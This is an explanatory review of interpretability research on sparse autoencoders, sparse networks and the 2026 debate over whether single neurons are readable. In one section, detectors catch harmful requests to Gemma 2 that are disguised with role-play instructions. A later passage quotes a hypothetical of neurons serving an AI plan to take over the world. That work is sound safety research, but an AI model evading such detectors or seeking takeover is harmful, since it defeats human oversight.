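Adebayo and colleagues had tested heat maps by replacing a network's weights with random numbers. Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied the same test to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025, revised January 2026). They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on versions of those models with random weights.

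For each of 100 features per autoencoder, a language model wrote a description from examples, then used it to judge whether the tokens marked in other texts were the right ones. In the larger models, the trained and random versions had similar average scores, and their autoencoders rebuilt the activations about equally well. As a control, the researchers gave each token a new list of random numbers every time it appeared, and the scores fell to about the level of guessing.

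One likely reason is that text itself has many sparse patterns, and a random network preserves some of them. A feature that responds only to the word "nature" is easy to describe whether or not the network has learned anything about nature. However, features in random models mostly responded to one or a few tokens in every layer, while those in trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers.

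Bricken and colleagues had made a similar check in 2023 by shuffling the weights of their one-layer model. They found many single-token features, but few others that made sense. Heap and colleagues also found a larger difference in their smallest models, so the two results are compatible. A high average score shows that people or programs can describe the features, but not that the model learned them. The Arabic feature has better support, because ablating it changed the model's predictions in the expected way.

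*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder. One version froze the feature directions at their random starting values during training. When its reconstructions replaced the language model's activations, the model did only modestly worse than with a fully trained autoencoder. A version that allowed small adjustments to the directions did about as well as the fully trained one, and sometimes better. In a test that used the five most informative features to recognise a concept, the frozen versions trailed by only 3 to 8 percent. A score that nearly random directions can also reach is weak evidence that trained autoencoders find the right features, though it doesn't show that the features they find are random.

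### What the reconstruction loses

In practice, replacing a model's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction makes the model worse, so the dictionary doesn't contain everything the model uses. Researchers often report the share of the loss that the reconstruction recovers. Suppose a model has a loss of 3.00, zeroing one layer raises it to 4.00, and using the reconstruction instead gives 3.21. The reconstruction then recovers 0.79 of the 1.00 increase, or 79 percent.

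That figure was for the dictionary of 4,096 features in *Towards Monosemanticity*. The largest dictionary, with 131,072 features, recovered 94.5 percent. These percentages can sound better than they are, because the baseline is the model with a whole layer zeroed, which is a very low standard. In 2024 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead compared against models trained with less computation, and found that GPT-4, with its activations passed through an autoencoder with 16 million features, performed about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

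The missing part is unlikely to be harmless noise, since the model's predictions get worse without it. Bricken and colleagues expected that explaining the last few percent would take a very large number of rare features, each adding little.

### A simpler method does better

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders help with a practical task, detecting when users ask the language model Gemma 2 for something harmful. The test included harmless requests that looked harmful, and harmful requests disguised in ways the detectors had not seen in training, such as with new role-playing instructions.

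The simple alternative was a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the model's activations, like the one that gives the concept direction in TCAV. The researchers had expected a detector that used only a few autoencoder features to work better on new disguises, because it would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

- The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new kinds of request.
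- A detector that used a single autoencoder feature could not even fit the training data.
- A detector with about 20 features did well on requests like those in training, but clearly worse on the new ones.
- Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.
- A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction also did worse on new requests than one trained on the original activations.

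The autoencoder's features did help the researchers notice that the harmful and harmless examples differed in irrelevant formatting, such as brackets at the end. They corrected this before the comparison, and the correction helped the linear probe too.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reached a similar conclusion from a larger set of detection tasks. Autoencoders sometimes performed best on a single data set, but adding them to a collection of standard methods did not consistently improve results. Simpler methods could also find accidental patterns in the data.

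Smith and colleagues announced that their team would give lower priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders. They cited their own and other teams' failed applications, and thought the field had invested too much in the method. They still kept it for exploring data and investigating unexplained behaviour.

### Replies to the negative results

Sam Marks, who had used autoencoder features to edit classifiers, replied that these experiments don't test whether an autoencoder separates a model's activations correctly. Even a perfect dictionary might not produce a better detector, because a detector limited to a few features doesn't necessarily generalise better than one without that limit. He also pointed out that a linear probe used only as a classifier explains nothing about the model.

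This is a good objection to the comparison with 1 or 20 features. It is weaker against the last result in the list, where the probe could use the whole reconstruction and still did worse. That result suggests that the autoencoder discards information about harmful requests, however many features the detector uses.

The DeepMind researchers answered that they had changed course because several practical tasks had failed, not just one experiment, and because the features had other problems, such as not responding when their concept was present. They argued that if the dictionaries had found the right concepts, they should have performed almost as well as a simple probe. Another participant suggested that the model's concept of "harmful" might differ slightly from people's. A feature could then describe the model correctly and still be a poor detector of what people consider harmful.

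Marks saw more promise in cases where people use their understanding of the features. He and his colleagues had worked on a classifier that inferred people's professions from short biographies and relied partly on gender. They looked through its features and switched off those related to gender, without needing examples that separated gender from profession. Later work found that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well. Marks accepted that this made the original result less impressive, but he still thought the approach could help where nobody can collect the right examples.

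By the end of the exchange, both sides described sparse autoencoders as useful for grouping a model's activations and suggesting hypotheses, but neither expected the current versions to produce a complete list of a model's true features.

Researchers in 2026 often use them in this more limited way. De Santis and colleagues, for example, used an autoencoder only to suggest concepts for their bottleneck model. Others try to repair the method. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) concerns the reliability of TopK autoencoders, which replace the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active features. If the limit is 32 and 33 features apply to a token, one has to stay off.

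### Networks with sparse weights

A different response is to train a network that is easier to read from the start. In November 2025, Gao and other researchers at OpenAI described small transformers trained with nearly all their weights forced to zero. In the sparsest, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Because each neuron connects to few others, a person can follow its connections without first translating the activations into features.

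For each of several simple tasks, they removed every part of the model that the task didn't require. One task was to close quoted text in computer code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The remaining circuit uses two neurons in an early layer. One responds to any quotation mark, and the other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention step uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. On average, such circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss.

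This approach limits how many connections each neuron has, whereas the one that Bricken and colleagues gave up limited how many neurons are active at once. Their example of the neuron for both A and B still applies, since a neuron with few connections can also have two meanings. The main drawback is that sparse models need far more computation than ordinary ones to reach the same performance. The published examples are also small, and sparse models don't explain the models that people already use.

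### Decomposing the weights

Parameter decomposition works on an existing network but divides up its weights instead of its activations. The aim is to write the weights as a sum of simple components, only a few of which matter for any one input.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) tests this on the toy model of superposition, where the right answer is known. For the pentagon, W has two rows and five columns, and each column is the direction of one feature. The correct components are five tables of the same size. Each keeps one column of W and has zeros everywhere else, so they add up to W. If only the first feature is present, then

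Wx = x₁W₁

where W₁ is the first column. Removing the other four components hardly changes the output.

To find such components, the method learns to predict how much each one matters for a given input. It then removes random amounts of the components that it predicts don't matter, and training adjusts the components until these removals barely change the output. The method therefore uses ablation to find its components, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns its features without testing what the network does with them.

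The components also have to add up to the network's actual weights, so they should leave no unexplained remainder, unlike an attribution graph, which has error terms. But an exact sum may still be the wrong one, because there are infinitely many ways to write W as a sum of five tables, and in a large language model nobody knows which columns to expect.

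## The 2026 dispute over whether single neurons can be read

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders became popular because single neurons seemed too mixed up to read. Nick Cammarata helped create that impression when he co-wrote the 2020 study that presented neuron 4e:55, which responds to cats and cars, as a mixture of unrelated features. On 15 October 2026, Cammarata, by then a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence. He now thinks most neurons have one main job and that researchers can study them directly, without first training a second network to untangle them.

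Cammarata calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis. It still drew an unusual amount of attention, and supporters and critics often argued about different claims. There are at least three:

1. The inputs that strongly activate a neuron have a pattern in common.
2. A person or a program can describe this pattern well enough to predict when the neuron will be active.
3. The descriptions of many neurons add up to the reason for a decision.

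A neuron could respond to a single pattern that nobody has words for. Even if every neuron in a network were well described, people might still be unable to follow their combined effect.

### The cat and car neuron reread

Cammarata now thinks that 4e:55 detects a V shape, found in both a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes suppress it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that foxes' faces also activate it, but a Dobermann's face and a snail's shell do not.

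The pool table and the train are the best evidence that the neuron's strong responses share a pattern, because nobody would expect a neuron for "cats or cars" to respond to them. But almost any set of pictures has something in common if the description can be as abstract as the observer likes. The curve detectors in the same network passed stricter tests, including one with plain drawn curves. An equivalent test for 4e:55 would use bare V shapes, and cats' faces with the points rounded off. The new reading also has to account for the cats' legs that activated the neuron in 2020.

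Head Topics reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. The old and new readings therefore overlap on much of what activates the neuron, but differ on why cats and cars both activate it.

Later parts of the essay, quoted at length in thezvi's *I Can See Everything*, apply the same approach more widely. Cammarata counts more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. When a neuron puzzles him, he asks how he would describe it without using groups of nouns. This helps him notice shapes and poses, but also makes it easier to see a pattern where there is none. One could measure that risk by mixing the top images of two unrelated neurons and counting how often people still find one thing that unites the images.

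### Neurons that branch out

Cammarata attributes most mixed-looking neurons to a process he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron first learns one pattern and then comes to detect related ones during training. One neuron in a language model detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last patterns would call the neuron polysemantic. Cammarata says the idea first appeared in a little-noticed part of the 2021 study of CLIP's multimodal neurons, before he had watched neurons develop during training.

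Recursive generalization predicts that each of a neuron's meanings leads to the next. If the network instead stores unrelated features together just because they seldom interfere, as superposition holds, then one meaning gives no clue to the others.

An example from the essay shows how hard it can be to tell the two apart. A neuron in a large language model responded mostly to "pr", but also to web addresses written in base64. When Cammarata decoded the addresses, he found words with "pr". In base64, "pro" becomes "cHJv" and "pre" becomes "cHJl", so a network can learn that "cHJ" often stands for "pr" without decoding anything. An analyst who didn't decode the addresses would have recorded that the neuron responded to an arbitrary mixture.

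A chain of associations can connect nearly any two things if it has enough links, so finding a plausible chain afterwards is weak evidence for this account. Better evidence would be that the neuron learned the meanings in the chain's order, which researchers can check using copies of the network saved during training. Cammarata reports that the pattern has held everywhere he has looked.

He also retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to its design, keeping the size and training data the same. The original's last layer had almost no easily interpretable neurons, but he judges 99 to 100 percent of that layer's neurons easily interpretable in the retrained version. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller ones, a single neuron responded to many kinds of car, while in the larger ones separate neurons responded to particular kinds. If superposition occurred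 because networks lacked room, neurons in the smaller ones should have responded to unrelated things.

This is a strong argument against blaming the messy layers on a shortage of neurons, because the improved network has no more neurons than the original. But it depends on Cammarata's judgement of what is easily interpretable, and it doesn't make the original InceptionV1 readable. He agrees that the old design still produces messy deep layers, although he traces even the least legible neurons he can find to growth into neighbouring patterns.

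Cammarata's other argument concerns the 2020 circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread over several dog neurons. He now says that nothing in the network uses the combined signal from those neurons. Calling this superposition would make sense if a later neuron combined them to recover the car. He adds that he never saw another such circuit and knows of no other published case.

### How to arrive at 90 percent

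The essay's most quoted figure comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. About 90 percent of the model's neuron poles had one main function, often with minor related ones; about 7 percent had two related functions; and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. Neurons that output max(0, s) have only a positive pole, but neurons in the Qwen models compare the representation x of a token with two templates, g and u, and output

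a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x), where SiLU(s) = s / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

The first factor works as a gate. It is close to g · x when g · x is large and positive, and close to zero when g · x is large and negative. If g · x is 3, the gate is 2.86. A score of 2 on the second template then gives an activation of 5.7, and a score of −2 gives −5.7. The two activations have opposite effects on later layers, so the auditors treat them as two units.

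A neuron whose positive pole responds to one subject and whose negative pole responds to an unrelated one therefore counts as two successes. If 90 percent of poles have a single function, and a neuron's two poles are independent, both will have a single function in only 81 percent of neurons.

The result also depends on the activation cutoff the auditor chooses. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines of the period. In an invented example, such a neuron has 10,000 recorded activations, with a maximum of 10. The top 20 are above 5 and all concern the Titanic, while the next 80 are between 2 and 5 and concern other voyages. An auditor who examines only activations above half the maximum finds a single subject, the Titanic, while one who examines the top 1 percent finds mostly other voyages.

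Someone also has to decide what counts as one job. Responding to the Titanic and to other voyages could be two jobs or one job with an offshoot, and Cammarata says the same about similar idioms in two languages. Some apparent second jobs came from a flaw in the tool, which looked only at the text before a token. It missed, for example, that the Titanic neuron was often active because the next word was "boat." Cammarata warns against treating the 90 percent figure as precise, and says he included a number partly because early readers felt lost without one. In smaller sets that he examined more closely, about 97 percent of the strong activations did not look like arbitrary mixtures.

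Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. Several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Allowing offshoots makes the essay's claim easier to satisfy, but the claim would still fail if the offshoots were unrelated.

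As thezvi points out, the 90 percent isn't directly comparable with the 1.7 percent of neurons that Cammarata and others found interpretable in a 2023 OpenAI project, although many readers compared the two. The 2023 project studied GPT-2 XL, an older model with 307,200 neurons. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata has since gone back to this model and estimates that about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. Chance could shift that figure by about 4 points in either direction. Since the model has not changed, the whole rise from 1.7 to 70 percent must come from better tools and a different standard, but the two figures don't show how much is due to each.

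### Tests on a newer model

On 10 November, Goodfire published a technical companion to the essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). Cammarata is one of its five authors. The paper studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model divides most of its neurons into groups called experts, and a small network called a router picks a few experts for each token.

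| Test | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zero the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts | The intact model | Loss rises by 2.9% |
| Predict from a description whether a neuron is active in a passage | Random text | 95% accuracy |
| Simulate a neuron's strong activations, token by token, from its description | The most damage from ablating the neuron that could be restored | 73% of that damage recovered |
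| Write text that activates a neuron | A collection of 10 billion tokens | Stronger activation than anywhere in the collection |

The first result means that only a few neurons matter much for each token. For example, if the original loss is 2.00, the typical probability of the correct token is 13.5 percent, and a 2.9 percent rise in the loss lowers it to 12.8 percent. The strongest activations evidently account for most of the model's performance, so it makes sense to concentrate on describing them.

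But this doesn't show that those activations share a pattern. Bricken and colleagues' neuron, which activates for the signs of both A and B, would pass the same test if A and B were rare. Tigges and colleagues therefore separately traced which earlier parts of the model drive each neuron's activation and how later parts use its output, then grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode with far more effect than the others.

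They define a mode by its role in the computation and treat the similarity of the texts as secondary. This is sensible for anyone who wants to know what a neuron contributes, but it can give a different answer from looking at the texts, because two unrelated texts may belong to the same mode if the model processes them the same way.

Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. One of their examples responds mainly to Colorado but, in rare cases, to "tornado". Neither the shared letters "ado" nor the fact that Colorado has tornadoes shows why the network paired the two, though an observer could easily offer either as the reason.

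The other tests check whether a description can predict a neuron's activity. Telling a passage that activates the neuron from random text is fairly easy. If a neuron responds only to Colorado, someone who knows only that it has to do with American states would often succeed. Telling a passage about Colorado from passages about Utah and Wyoming would be harder.

Accuracy on a balanced test can also overstate how well a description predicts when a rarely active neuron will be active. Suppose a neuron is active in one passage in a thousand, and its description is right for 95 percent of active passages and 95 percent of inactive ones. In 100,000 passages, the description would correctly flag 95 of the 100 active ones but wrongly flag 4,995 of the others. Fewer than 2 percent of the flagged passages would be ones where the neuron is active.

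The simulation test is more demanding, because the description has to be good enough to predict how active the neuron is at each token. If ablating a neuron raised the loss by 0.012, and at most 0.010 of that increase could be reversed, a typical simulation would reverse about 0.0073. This figure applies to strong activations and one neuron's contribution, so it isn't comparable with the 79 percent of loss recovered in *Towards Monosemanticity*, where the autoencoder replaced a whole layer's activations.

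Writing new text is a good way to test whether a description captures something that activates the neuron, but it can't show that the description is complete. A text full of references to Colorado might produce a record activation without revealing that the neuron also responds to tornadoes.

### Larger models use more neurons per token

On 28 November, a pseudonymous author or group posted a reply on the forum LessWrong, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026). The reply repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights, measuring how many of each model's strongest neurons must be kept on each token so that the loss rises by no more than 2.9 percent. The work has had no formal review, and the pseudonym makes it hard to check who did it or what interest they have in the result.

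The share of neurons needed for each token fell with size in all four families of ordinary models, which supports the Goodfire researchers' view. In Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token rose about twentyfold.

| Family | Weights | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
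|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Part of this increase may come from the relative limit, which is stricter in absolute terms for models with lower loss. For example, a limit of 2.9 percent allows a rise of 0.087 for a small model with a loss of 3.0, but only 0.058 for a large model with a loss of 2.0.

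The study also shows that the model is sparse, but less so than the original 92.2 percent suggests. Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, but they also kept all of a shared expert that is active for every token. Counting that expert, they kept about 18 percent of the active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, 12 percent were enough.

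A neuron in an expert can also look selective because of the tokens it receives. It receives only those the router sends to that expert, and the router may send similar tokens to the same expert. In two mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering program, rather than the router, grouped the tokens. inneratom-ai has not yet tried this on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token, so the result may differ.

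The post's title claims more than these measurements support. They show how many neurons are needed, but a model could use 286,000 neurons on each token and each neuron could still have a clear function.

### Where superposition might be

On 27 November, Linda Linsefors argued that superposition belongs to a transformer's residual stream and not to its MLP neurons. MLP (multilayer perceptron) is the usual name for the hidden layers of neurons in a transformer. The residual stream is a list of numbers that the model keeps for each token. Every attention step and MLP layer reads this list and adds its output to it.

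The difference in size gives her argument some support. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, but its residual stream is only 1,600 numbers long. Each neuron adds a multiple of its own direction to the stream, and at most 1,600 directions can all be at right angles to each other. There are 192 times as many neurons as that, so their directions must overlap, even if every neuron has exactly one meaning.

A study by Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore supports this for tokens. The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably* reports that they examined the output layers of four families of models and found that every token had a direction in the same limited space. These directions overlapped, and the overlap was inversely proportional to the model's width.

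The toy model of superposition fits this picture. Its hidden activations are plain weighted sums, like the numbers in the residual stream. One could rotate the pentagon by any angle and adjust the output templates to match without changing the result, so a single number in that layer has no special meaning. An MLP neuron, however, applies its nonlinear step to its own score, so rotating the layer's activations at that point would change what the layer computes. There is therefore a reason for training to make individual MLP neurons useful, but not individual positions in the stream.

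On this view, readable neurons are compatible with superposition, so Cammarata's results do not refute the toy model. The view may also help explain the weak activations. A neuron that compares its templates with a stream carrying many features will pick up some interference from absent features, and setting such small signals to zero should do little harm.

Some evidence still suggests that some features are spread over MLP neurons. In the one-layer model Bricken and colleagues studied, no single neuron matched the feature for Arabic script. That model was very small, so its neurons may have responded to a wider range of inputs than those of present-day models. A sharp division between the residual stream and the neurons would have to hold in such cases too.

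### From descriptions to reasons

Even complete descriptions of single neurons might not explain a decision, because it can depend on how neurons combine. In a deliberately absurd example reported by Hindustan Times, Nanda says that a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with one for socks. The same problem appears in the small network for exclusive-or. "OR" and "AND" describe its two hidden neurons perfectly, but the network gets its answer by subtracting one activation from the other. With 286,000 neurons, there are about 41 billion pairs.

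Some recent results are less discouraging. inneratom-ai credits the research organisation Transluce with showing in November 2025 that circuits made of neurons can be both small and faithful. A particular answer may depend on far fewer neurons than the model needs to keep all its predictions accurate.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which came from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for two unrelated questions, one about password-cracking software and one about a Gospel's author. In both cases it adds the token "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the evangelist. An automated description of the texts that activate the neuron didn't mention the name.

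Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is good evidence that a neuron's contribution is usually clear on a given occasion, but the same neuron could still make an unrelated contribution on another. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. This bears directly on the model's reasons because it links the neurons' descriptions to whether an answer changes. But related concepts can support a wrong answer as well as a right one, so a list of them doesn't show how the model combined them.

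Other critics doubt that the essay changes the overall prospects. *MIT Technology Review* collected several responses, which *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of leading models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture.

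Hilton's 0.01 percent and Cammarata's 90 percent need not contradict each other, because Hilton's figure is an estimate of how much of a model's working people understand, while Cammarata's is the share of poles with one main job. A person could know the job of every part in a factory and still be unable to explain why it produced one faulty car. There is also no agreed unit for measuring understanding, so neither number can settle the argument.

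Potts's criticism applies better to the claim about reasons than to the claim that neurons can be described, which the companion paper has since supported with evidence. Cammarata himself calls it "highly speculative" that reading neurons might be most of what interpretability needs. He expects understanding to become easier as people work out more of a network, because each explained neuron limits what its neighbours can mean. He has also said that some people took his claims too far and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. Even Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a favourable reply, accepts that he may be right about the finding but wrong about its significance.

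A direct test would replace the activations of many neurons at once with activations simulated from their descriptions. Small errors in the simulations may cancel out or build up from layer to layer. Recovering 73 percent of the restorable damage from one neuron doesn't show which will happen.

### Goodfire's commercial interest

Goodfire has a financial reason to want people to believe that networks are readable. The company was worth $1.25 billion in February 2026, according to IBTimes UK. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI later considered buying it for more than $5 billion. During the talks, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

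The talks ended without a sale. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购* reports that Goodfire's managers thought the company could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several AI developers. In November, Goodfire agreed to place researchers inside OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the researchers will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and that Goodfire will also publish findings.

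This is a good reason to want independent checks, especially of judgements such as whether a neuron has one job, though it doesn't make the results wrong. Shone and Dunlap's study was done outside Goodfire, though Anthropic invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025. inneratom-ai plans to test the 90 percent figure by labelling neurons in a further study.
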